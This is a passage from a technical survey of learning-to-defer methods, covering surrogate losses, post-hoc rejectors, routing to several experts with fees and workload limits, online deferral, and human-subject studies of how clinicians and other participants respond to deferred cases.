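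*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary cross-entropy to train one part of the network to predict labels, and a separate yes-or-no loss to train another part to predict whether the expert is right. The paper focuses mainly on systems with several experts, where the older losses have further problems. With a single expert, the method is close to comparing confidences within one network. The label outputs are trained without using the expert's record, so training doesn't focus them on the cases that the expert gets wrong. Such a system should work well when the classifier is flexible, but it doesn't solve the two-group problem.

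### A loss that lets the classifier specialize

Consistency is a guarantee about unrestricted models, but the two-group example involves a restricted one. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for a different guarantee, *realizable consistency*. A loss has this property if minimizing it yields a classifier and rejector that make no system errors whenever such a pair exists among the permitted models, such as pairs of straight lines. Neither the extra-label loss nor the one-versus-all loss has this property.

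Their new loss is

$$-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbf 1\{M=y\}\,s\big).$$

When the expert is right, the new loss lets the network split its probability in any way between the true label and deferring. Suppose it gives 0.98 to deferring and 0.01 to the true label. The new loss is $-2\log 0.99=0.02$. The extra-label loss is $-\log0.01-\log0.98=4.6$, nearly all of it from the low probability on the true label, which the model will never have to predict because it defers. In the two-group example, a classifier trained with the new loss can defer on the majority group with almost no loss and fit its line to the minority group.

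The proof uses two facts. First, if a pair without errors exists, multiplying all its raw outputs by a large number pushes the probability of acceptable decisions toward 1, so the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. Second, the loss is at least 0.81 on every example the system gets wrong. The loss on an error is smallest when the expert is right but the model gives a wrong label. That label must have the largest of at least three outputs, so the true label and deferring share at most two thirds of the probability, and $-2\log(2/3)\approx 0.81$. Errors must therefore be rare when the average loss is near zero.

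The guarantee applies to the minimum of the loss, which can be hard to find. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false, no efficient algorithm can always find a straight-line classifier and rejector with a combined error rate noticeably below 50%, even when a perfect pair exists. The difficulty arises even with an expert who always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only where the classifier predicts "yes" and the rejector keeps the case, so training it means learning the overlap of two half-planes, which was already known to be hard. For small datasets, Mozannar and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which a commercial solver can solve exactly. On one set of 1,000 noisy cases, where the best possible error rate was 7.5%, the solver's error rate was 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and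 21.4% for the best older method.

On data from real people, the differences were much smaller. The table below gives system accuracies, and its last column is for deferring whenever the model's confidence is low, without using the expert's record.

| Task | New loss | Extra label | One-versus-all | Comparing confidences | Model's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, perfect pair exists | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
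| CIFAR-10, simulated expert | 79.5% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 62.1% | 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10H, annotators | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 91.3% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.0% | 66.8% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

The methods differ greatly only in the first two rows. In the first, the new loss is well ahead of the other four methods, while the extra-label loss does worse than comparing confidences. In the second, all three specialized losses beat both simpler methods. The researchers designed these two tasks with a sharp division between what the expert knows and doesn't know, and the classifier was linear or a small three-layer network. In the five rows with human labels, no method is best throughout, and the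 one that ignores the expert's record comes first on hate speech. The new loss in this table includes some ordinary cross-entropy on every case, with a tuned weight and threshold. This helps complex networks learn but gives up the guarantee. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences first. They suggest the exact solver for small datasets where a linear model is suitable, and their own loss more broadly, especially when the model has to be small.

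### Having both kinds of consistency

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't tell whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, placed it in a family of losses. When the cost of deferring is simply the expert's error, the family is

$$\Psi\big(p_y+\mathbf 1\{M=y\}\,s\big),$$

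where $\Psi$ is a function that shrinks to zero as its input approaches 1. Choosing $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ gives the 2023 loss, apart from the factor of 2. They prove realizable consistency for the whole family under mild conditions.

The choice $\Psi(t)=1-t$ clearly has both properties. Averaged over the cases that share an input, the loss is

$$1-\sum_k\eta_k\,p_k-a\,s,$$

which is the error rate of a system that picks its decision at random with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and $s$. The way to minimize it is to put all the probability on the decision most likely to be right. In the worked case that is deferring, with a loss of 0.2.

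Mao, Mohri and Zhong also present a proof that the logarithmic version is consistent, but a small counterexample contradicts it. Suppose the first label has probability 0.6, the second has 0.4, and the expert always predicts the first. The average loss is $-0.6\log(p_1+s)-0.4\log p_2$, which is minimized whenever $p_2=0.4$ and $p_1+s=0.6$. If $p_1$ and $s$ are both 0.3, the largest output is the one for the second label, so the model predicts that label and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. Versions between the logarithmic and the linear one fail in the same way when the two labels' probabilities are closer together.

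Training with the linear version can be slow to correct confident mistakes. If the network gives the true label a probability of only 0.01 and the expert is wrong, the gradient that raises that label's raw output has size 0.99 under the logarithmic loss and about 0.01 under the linear loss. Montreuil and colleagues found that a model trained with a related loss for several experts deferred every case in one of their tests.

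Mao, Mohri and Zhong did not have this problem with a single expert. On hate speech, reoffending and CIFAR-10H, the linear version and a near-linear version matched the best alternatives in system accuracy, with three runs per method. The clearest difference was in coverage. On CIFAR-10H, the model trained with the near-linear version answered 76.8% of cases, compared with 66.6% for the 2023 loss, and system accuracies were 96.8% and 96.6%. That would spare the annotators about 100 decisions per 1,000 images without adding errors.

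### Adding deferral to a finished model

All the losses above train the classifier and the rejector together, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls the single-stage approach. In the two-stage approach, also called post-hoc deferral, the developer trains only a rejector for an already finished classifier. For a fixed classifier, the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's actual chance by at least the fee.

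With one expert and no fee, this becomes an ordinary classification problem, as *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labeled cases with the radiologist's readings:

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 780 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 80 | 40 |

In 820 of these cases it makes no difference who decides, so the rejector only has to learn which of the two was right in the other 180. A table like this also helps to check quickly whether deferral is worth attempting. The model alone makes 120 errors, the radiologist alone makes 140, and no rejector could make fewer than 40. Rejectors overfit easily because fewer than a fifth of the expensive labels carry any information about whom to choose.

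If deferring has a fee, the developer can't discard the 820 cases. Suppose that on two kinds of image, when only the model or only the radiologist is right, it is the radiologist 80% of the time. If exactly one of them is right on 5% of the first kind and 50% of the second, deferring raises accuracy by 3 percentage points on the first kind and 30 on the second. With a fee of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, only the second kind is worth deferring. One remedy is to train the rejector to predict the difference between the model's and the expert's accuracy directly, scoring each case 1 if only the model was right, −1 if only the expert was, and 0 otherwise.

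Soen and colleagues instead train the rejector to distinguish two reweighted versions of the data, one that favors cases the model handles well and one that favors cases the expert handles well. Each case gets the weight $e^{-\ell/\gamma}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss in the first version and the expert's loss in the second, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If $\gamma=0.5$ and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong answer a weight of 0.135. The rejector defers on inputs that are relatively more common in the expert's version, where the ratio of the model's average weight to the expert's is low.

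| Image | Model's average weight | Expert's average weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.70 against 0.95) | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| B (0.70 against 0.60) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| C (0.90 against 0.99) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 1, the rejector defers A and C, as the best rule does. With a threshold of 0.8, it defers only A, so a hospital can reduce the radiologist's workload without retraining. Soen and colleagues proved that this *density-ratio* loss is consistent when all errors count equally, but for a particular fee it needs suitable values of $\gamma$ and a matching threshold. Their proof does not cover sweeping the threshold.

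Tests of the density-ratio loss used small networks that deferred to other networks, usually larger ones, on CIFAR-100 and sets of small medical images. With clean data, all the methods performed similarly. When the training labels were noisy, some categories were rare, or the expert was a specialist, the density-ratio loss was usually best or second best. Deferring on low model confidence did very badly with a specialist in skin images, because it ignores what the specialist is good at. Predicting the difference did best in some settings, including that one, but failed with a specialist in tissue images, possibly because of overfitting. No people took part, so these results mainly support using the density-ratio loss to pass cases between models.

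Post-hoc deferral is the better choice when the classifier takes a lot of resources to retrain, when several hospitals share it but have different radiologists, or when the expert is likely to change. In these cases, only the small rejector needs training. Post-hoc deferral also makes sense when the classifier is already about as accurate as its inputs allow, because specializing couldn't improve it much.

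Joint training is worth the extra work when three conditions hold. The classifier has to be small or the data limited, the expert has to be clearly better on some recognizable kinds of case, and the expert's answers have to be available for many training examples. Joint training also makes the system depend more on the expert. In the two-group example, the specialized classifier makes no errors on the minority group but may do no better than guessing on the majority. If the expert is unavailable and the model has to answer every case, it gets 30% wrong, while the ordinary classifier would get 25% wrong.

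## Working with several experts, limited time and few records

The training methods in the previous section need a recorded expert decision for every training case, and they assume one fixed expert who has time for every case the model defers. But a typical radiology department has several readers, each of whom has read only some of the old images, and on busy days they can't keep up with the new ones.

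### Choosing among experts with different fees

With several experts, the system has to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, give a general loss for this. A wrong answer from the model costs 1, and deferring to expert $j$ costs

$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\{M_j\neq Y\}+\beta_j,$$

where $M_j$ is the expert's label, $\alpha_j$ is the penalty for an expert's error and $\beta_j$ is a *consultation fee*. If $\alpha_j=1$, the expected cost of asking an expert is the expert's chance of error plus the fee, and the best decision is the one with the lowest expected cost.

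Suppose the fee is 0.02 for a resident, 0.05 for a general radiologist and 0.12 for a chest specialist. The table shows expected costs, with the chance of being right in brackets.

| Image | Model | Resident | General radiologist | Specialist | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.05 (95%) | 0.06 (96%) | 0.08 (97%) | 0.13 (99%) | model |
| Unclear | 0.20 (80%) | 0.14 (88%) | 0.12 (93%) | 0.15 (97%) | general radiologist |
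| Rare disease | 0.45 (55%) | 0.37 (65%) | 0.30 (75%) | 0.17 (95%) | specialist |

The specialist is the most accurate on every image but is the best choice only for the rare disease. On 100 unclear images, the specialist would make 4 fewer errors than the general radiologist, but the extra fees would cost as much as 7 errors.

To train such a system, Mao and colleagues give the network one output per label and one per expert, and minimize

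$$-\log p_y-\sum_j(1-c_j)\log s_j,$$

where $p_y$ is the output for the true label and $s_j$ the output for expert $j$. With one expert and no fee, this is the extra-label loss. The costs must not exceed 1. With a fee of 0.12, a wrong answer from the specialist costs 1.12, so the specialist's term changes sign and training can lower the loss without limit by pushing $s_j$ toward 0. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, avoid this by dividing such an expert's cost by $1+\beta_j$, but that gives expensive experts a discount. On the unclear image, the resident's cost falls from 0.14 to 0.137 and the specialist's from 0.15 to 0.134, which reverses their order.

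Adding experts also makes the outputs harder to tell apart, because they must sum to 1. Without fees, the outputs for the specialist and the general radiologist on the unclear image would be 0.257 and 0.246 at the minimum, so a 4-point gap in accuracy becomes a 1-point gap in the outputs. The theoretical guarantee also weakens. When the permitted models include the best possible one, a surrogate loss that is $\varepsilon$ above its minimum keeps the deferral loss within $\sqrt2\,(n+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of its own minimum, where $n$ is the number of experts. To guarantee a deferral loss within 0.05 of its minimum, training must reduce $\varepsilon$ to 0.00031 with one expert and 0.00008 with three.

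This is a single-stage loss. In the two-stage version, the already trained classifier counts as one more expert, and the rejector learns which expert to use. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) looked for losses of both kinds that also have realizable consistency, which guarantees that the system makes no errors if some permitted model makes none.

| Loss | Consistent | Realizable consistency |
|---|---|---|
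| Single-stage, 2023 | yes | no |
| Two-stage, 2023 | yes | only if each expert's cost is constant |
| Single-stage, 2025, linear version | yes | yes |
| Two-stage, 2025 | yes, with extra assumptions for more than two experts | yes, with the same assumptions |

When there are no fees and $m$ of the experts are right about a case, their single-stage loss is

$$(1-m)\,\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j\ \text{right}}\Psi(p_y+s_j).$$

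$\Psi$ can be the negative logarithm with one expert, but not with several. If two experts are right, the first term becomes $\log p_y$, which falls without limit as $p_y$ shrinks. The linear choice $\Psi(u)=1-u$ avoids this and simplifies the loss to 1 minus the total probability on the true label and on the experts who are right. As with a single expert, training with this loss can be slow to correct confident mistakes.

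### Paying for information as well as expertise

Giving an expert more information can lower the total cost more than asking a better expert. Suppose the hospital can retrieve a patient's earlier scans for a fee of 0.03. If the scans raise the resident's accuracy on the unclear image from 88% to 96%, the resident's total cost is $0.04+0.02+0.03=0.09$, lower than anyone's in the table. If they raise the general radiologist's accuracy only from 93% to 95%, they aren't worth the fee.

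*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies this joint choice and shows that an obvious way to train it fails. That method uses separate scores to choose the expert and the information, and multiplies their losses. Suppose the first expert's penalty is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The first expert without extra information is the best choice. But with exponential losses, training compares the experts by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are an expert's two penalties. This value is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second. The first expert's value is higher because it includes the penalty with extra information, an option the system would never use with that expert.

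Their own method estimates how often each combination of expert and information fails, separately for cases where a reference expert is right and cases where it is wrong. If a combination fails on 10% of cases where the reference expert is right and 60% where it is wrong, and the reference expert is wrong on 20% of cases, the overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=20\%$. Every labeled record shows whether the reference expert was right, so records without the paid information still help. On a fraud-detection task with 8,000 purchases of information for training, the average cost of errors and fees was 0.256 when the purchases were spread over many records, and 0.263 when the researchers bought all four kinds of information for 2,000 records. The gains are small, and the researchers measured them on the same development data they used to choose settings. The experts were all models.

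### Learning from incomplete records

Having ten radiologists each label 10,000 training images would take 100,000 readings, but a hospital's archive may hold only one reading per image. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) use records of this kind to train one model that takes a case and an expert's identity and predicts whether that expert will be right. The model can learn what the experts have in common from everyone's records and still pick up individual differences. But the records have to cover each expert's work on all kinds of cases. If a hospital has always sent rare diseases to one specialist, its archive can't show how well anyone else would diagnose them.

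Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, estimate the missing decisions with expectation–maximization, a method that alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current models to estimate what each absent expert would have said about a case and who should decide it.
2. Retrain the models on the real decisions and these estimates, weighting each estimate by its probability.

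If the current model of a radiologist gives "abnormal" a 70% probability on an image the radiologist hasn't read, the second step trains on both possible readings, with a weight of about 0.7 on "abnormal" and 0.3 on "normal". The true label also shifts these weights. An older approach fills in each missing reading with a single predicted label and trains on it as if it were real, so prediction errors carry over into the rejector.

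Nguyen and colleagues hid some expert decisions and measured the system's accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage. The table includes FixMatch, a standard method for filling in missing labels.

| Data and experts | Decisions hidden | Skipping absent experts | Filling gaps with FixMatch | Probabilistic method | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated | 30% | 72.8% | 67.4% | 73.3% | 75.4% |
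| CIFAR-100, 2 simulated | 70% | 67.7% | 66.5% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Colon tissue, 2 people | 70% | 87.1% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| Mouse bone, 8 people | 70% | 81.3% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 79.6% |

On CIFAR-100, hiding 70% of the decisions lowers accuracy by 4.2 points with the probabilistic method and 7.7 points with the simplest one. In the mouse-bone row, every method unexpectedly did better with most of the decisions hidden. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to differences in the experts' accuracy between the training and test images, which led systems with full records to rely too much on whoever had done best in training. Their method needs a separate model of each expert, which takes a lot of computation for large teams.

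A newly hired expert has no records. *Learning to Defer to a Population* describes a rejector that adapts to an unfamiliar expert from a small set of example decisions, by looking for those that resemble the current case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) removes the training step and chooses experts using conformal prediction.

### Sharing out limited time

A system that picks the best decision-maker for each case separately may send every case to one excellent expert. Alves and colleagues instead assign a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, at once. A solver looks for the assignment expected to produce the most correct decisions without giving any expert more than a set number of cases.

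Suppose two experts can take one case each, and their chances of being right are:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If the system handles case 1 first and sends it to A, case 2 has to go to B, and A and B will together make 0.45 errors on average. Sending case 1 to B and case 2 to A reduces that to 0.20.

Alves and colleagues tested batch assignment on artificial bank-account applications modeled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and a classifier and nine simulated analysts shared the flagged ones in roughly equal parts. The training data had about 2,900 decisions per analyst. The table gives the loss per 100 flagged applications, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a false alarm as 0.057. The columns differ in how many legitimate applications the first model flagged.

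| Method | 5% of legitimate applications flagged | 15% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides them all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Share them out at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best available expert, case by case | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Batch assignment | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The reported cost reduction averaged 8.4% across six combinations of flagging rates and costs. Batch planning may not explain all of it, because the case-by-case method also differed in using a separate model of each analyst instead of a shared one. In the setting with the fewest flagged cases and the lowest false-alarm cost, batch assignment did no better than random assignment, and the estimates of the analysts' accuracy were worse than chance. The experiment also fixed the classifier's share at about a tenth, so it doesn't show how many applications the classifier could decide alone.

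Batch assignment may give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's error rate look worse than a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases. These cases allow a fair comparison and provide records for retraining.

Heavy workloads can cause errors. Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day with 162 readings, compared with an average of 50. Their method can limit each decision-maker's average share of cases during training. In a test on colon-tissue images, the classifier handled about a quarter of the images and three experts handled the rest. Without limits, the system sent 46% of all images to the most accurate expert and was right 97.4% of the time. Giving the experts equal shares cut that expert's load to 26% and the system's accuracy to 96.4%, or about one more error per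 100 images. The true difference may be smaller, since the comparison assumes the busiest expert doesn't tire.

Simply penalizing the system for missing a workload target worked badly. When Nguyen and colleagues aimed for 20% coverage on CIFAR-100, a penalty weight of 1 gave 0% coverage and a weight of 50 gave 100%. Weights in between didn't settle on 20% either. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) also builds the target share into training, and its method can learn from several unreliable labels per case when nobody knows the true one.

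### How a queue changes the threshold

A daily limit doesn't account for how busy the experts are at a given moment. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that either answers a question or adds it to a queue for experts, who are always right. Each wrong answer adds a penalty of $c_e$, each review adds $c_{\text{exp}}$, and each waiting question adds $c_{\text{hold}}$ per round. Deferring a question therefore adds the penalty for the review plus the penalties for all the extra waiting it causes.

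The calculation is simplest for the last question of the day. If $b$ questions are already waiting and the experts finish one per round with probability $\mu$, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least

$$t(b)=1-\frac{1}{c_e}\Big[c_{\text{exp}}+\frac{c_{\text{hold}}}{\mu}\,(b+1-\mu)\Big].$$

With the values from their main experiments, $c_e=1$, $c_{\text{exp}}=0.25$, $c_{\text{hold}}=0.03$ and $\mu=0.35$, this gives:

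| Questions waiting | Cost of deferring | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |

If an answer is 50% likely to be right, the system should defer the question when the queue is empty but give the answer when three others are waiting. Coverage and selective risk therefore both rise in busy hours. With three questions waiting, doubling the experts' speed would raise the threshold for answering from 44% to 61%. Thresholds are lower earlier in the day because a deferred question can also delay questions that arrive later.

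### Learning while the system is in use

These thresholds are useful only if the system has an accurate estimate of how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues' system learns this from the experts' reviews. But the experts review only the deferred questions, so nobody checks the answers the model gives itself, and each review arrives only after the question has passed through the queue.

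If a system learns the model's accuracy only from the questions it defers, a mistaken estimate can become permanent. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, so the system should defer those questions when the queue is empty. There is a 22% chance that the first three answers reviewed are all correct. A system that trusts the observed average will then estimate the accuracy at 100% and stop deferring those questions, which also stops the reviews that could correct the estimate.

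Their algorithm, KL-PBD, instead uses a cautious lower bound on accuracy. When it is set up for 100,000 questions, three right answers out of three give a bound of only about 1%, and the bound passes 69% only after 39 right answers in a row. Until then the system tends to keep deferring, although a long queue can stop it from doing so. Saketos and colleagues proved that the total extra loss from having to learn grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the average per question shrinks toward zero.

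They ran simulations with two small Qwen language models, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On mathematics questions, a system that treated agreement as a calibrated probability did about as well as KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. Treating agreement as calibrated on these questions led to 20 to 65 times as much extra cost as using a less cautious variant of KL-PBD. That variant had the lowest extra cost in all six tests.

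The available experts can also change from one case to the next. Dang and colleagues allow for this when the system finds out whether the decision it used was right but not what the other experts would have said. To keep learning about all of them, the system sometimes picks an available option at random, with a chance that falls from 10% at the 1,000th case to 1% at the millionth. A result from an option that had a 2% chance of selection gets 50 times the normal weight to make up for its rarity.

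Under fairly strong assumptions, the total extra cost over $T$ cases grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Dang and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, $\sqrt T$, but its main condition nearly rules out useful experts. They score each label by its probability and each expert by 1 minus the expected cost. For 10,000 cases, the condition requires one option to hold at least 99% of the total score in every case. The label scores sum to 1, so if an expert has an expected cost of 0.1, and therefore a score of 0.9, no option can hold more than 53%. In a test on 100,000 news articles, the system mostly chose experts who were accurate on the articles it sent them, even though the three simulated experts came and went and changed specialties.

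An inaccurate expert can be worth consulting if the errors are predictable. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 4 degrees too high on average, with a random error that has a variance of 1. Its average squared error is $4^2+1=17$. If the system's own forecast has an average squared error of 9 and a consultation costs 2, asking looks like a waste. Once the system has learned to subtract the 4 degrees, asking costs $1+2=3$ and is clearly worthwhile. (This goes beyond deferring in the strict sense, since the expert's answer no longer stands.)

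An expert appears inaccurate until the system has learned to correct the expert's answers, and a system that stops consulting the expert too early will never learn to do so. Montreuil and colleagues' method therefore estimates how much of an expert's apparent error could come from an unfinished correction, and favors consulting the expert while that amount is large. On four test streams, it had lower total costs, including fees, than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. The method needs the true outcome of every case, including those where it consulted no one. Weather forecasters have that by the next day, but a hospital may wait years to find out whether an X-ray read as normal was read correctly.

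## What people do with the cases they are handed

Most deferral methods assume that an expert will be as accurate on a deferred case as on similar cases in the training records. The rejector learns the expert's chance of being right, $a(x)$, from past decisions and treats it as fixed. Experiments with simulated experts make the same assumption, so they can't test it.

Deferred cases are usually harder than average, so an expert's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on those cases. Suppose a model defers 200 of every 1,000 images to a radiologist who is right on 90% of all images but only 75% of the deferred ones. If the model would have been right on 70% of those 200, deferring them avoids 10 errors, rather than the 40 one would expect from the 90% figure. A rejector that estimates the radiologist's accuracy $a(x)$ for each kind of image can avoid this mistake, but only if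 the radiologist performs as before.

People's accuracy can also change over a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, which is 110 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. A model that keeps the easy cases may make the work more tiring, because the expert gets only hard ones. Even methods that track workload can miss these changes in accuracy. Saketos and colleagues, for example, assume that experts are always right, however long the queue.

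Deferral also shows people that a case was difficult for the software, and they see a different mix of cases from the one they are used to.

### Telling people that the model deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of this information using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The model filtered out photographs without animals and deferred about 1% of all photographs, those with scores in an uncertain range. The researchers picked 80 deferred photographs, half of which the model had classified wrongly. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each photograph contained an animal. Every participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages.

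| Message with the photograph | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people only that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Adding the model's prediction made them less accurate.

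With every message, participants were far less accurate than the old records would suggest. In those records, individual volunteers agreed with the consensus label on 96.1% of photographs. Inexperience may explain some of the gap, since the participants had only brief training, but the deferred photographs were also much harder. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

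Deferred cases don't have to be hard for people, though. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, chose which distorted photographs to delegate by comparing a classifier's confidence with a person's predicted chance of being right. The 196 participants labeled 20 photographs each. Those who received delegated photographs were right 84.5% of the time if they knew about the delegation and 83.7% if they didn't, which was not a significant difference. The AI would have been right on 60% of the delegated photographs.

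Participants who labeled the photographs the AI delegated were right 17 percentage points more often than a control group that labeled randomly chosen photographs, which was right 67.1% of the time. The system had found photographs that suited people. Because the groups saw different photographs, the gap doesn't show that delegation made people work better. Together, the AI and the participants were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the system delegated only about 17% of the photographs.

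The two experiments differ in how the system chose which cases to hand over. Bondi and colleagues' system used only the model's score, and the photographs the model got wrong tended to be hard for people too. When participants did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance. Hemmer and colleagues' system also took account of where people tend to make mistakes.

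Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated to people, but not when people delegated to the AI.

### Missed treatments

Clinicians can react to deferral in a more harmful way. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for nine patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions of real cases. Such patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, and each condition is treated differently.

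The clinicians handled the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were probably wrong. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by checking them against the known diagnoses. They made about 11% of the hidden predictions correct ones, because no real rejector would be perfect. The results below are for the conditions on which the AI was usually wrong.

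| | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients treated for a condition they didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions reduced unnecessary treatment to about its level without AI but didn't reduce missed treatment. For every 100 treatments patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more than when working alone. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

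Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in the deferral group had confirmed, just before the first patient with AI assistance, that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Either explanation could account for the difference from the Serengeti experiment, where each photograph involved a single question, so a deferral covered the whole case.

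Training might help, since missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally. Every clinician treated the patients without AI first, so the order of the cases may have contributed to the main result.

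### When one answer dominates the deferred cases

A model often defers a much larger share of one kind of case than of another. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred about 10% of all images but 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If the condition is as common in new images as in the training set, it would appear in roughly 12% to 16% of the images deferred to the radiologist.

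To test how an uneven mix affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants recruited online to sort 150 galaxy pictures into "smooth" and "non-smooth". The pictures came from those one of the methods had deferred, and each group saw a different mix.

| Share of galaxies that were smooth | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 66% |
| 50% | 72% | 75% |
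| 90% | 62% | 65% |

Participants were worst at recognizing whichever type was most common. They received no feedback and no warning about the mix of types. In the two uneven groups, participants who had given the same answer many times in a row were more likely to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues think participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. They suggest warning people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one type.

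Earlier research on visual search found a different problem, in which people overlook targets that make up no more than about 10% of what they see, as in airport security and breast cancer screening. Radiologists expect most images to be normal, so the galaxy result may not apply to them. A set of deferred images in which disease is more common might even help them find it. A hospital would have to test this with its own readers.

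### Simulations on old medical records

Most of the medical evidence comes from applying a deferral rule to cases that clinicians have already decided. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposes *decision referral*, in which software classifies the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. The evaluation was retrospective, so it couldn't show how radiologists would respond to a referral.

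CoDoC, a system from Google, adds deferral to diagnostic software that the hospital can't modify. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, and *Nature Medicine* published it the following year. For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to estimate whether the software or the clinician is more reliable at each score. Typically, the software then decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between.

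Cancers are rare, so estimates at any one score can be erratic. CoDoC smooths them across neighboring scores. Leibig and colleagues' approach searches directly for the best thresholds. The two methods gave nearly identical results when there were many past cases to learn from, but CoDoC did better when there were few.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements.

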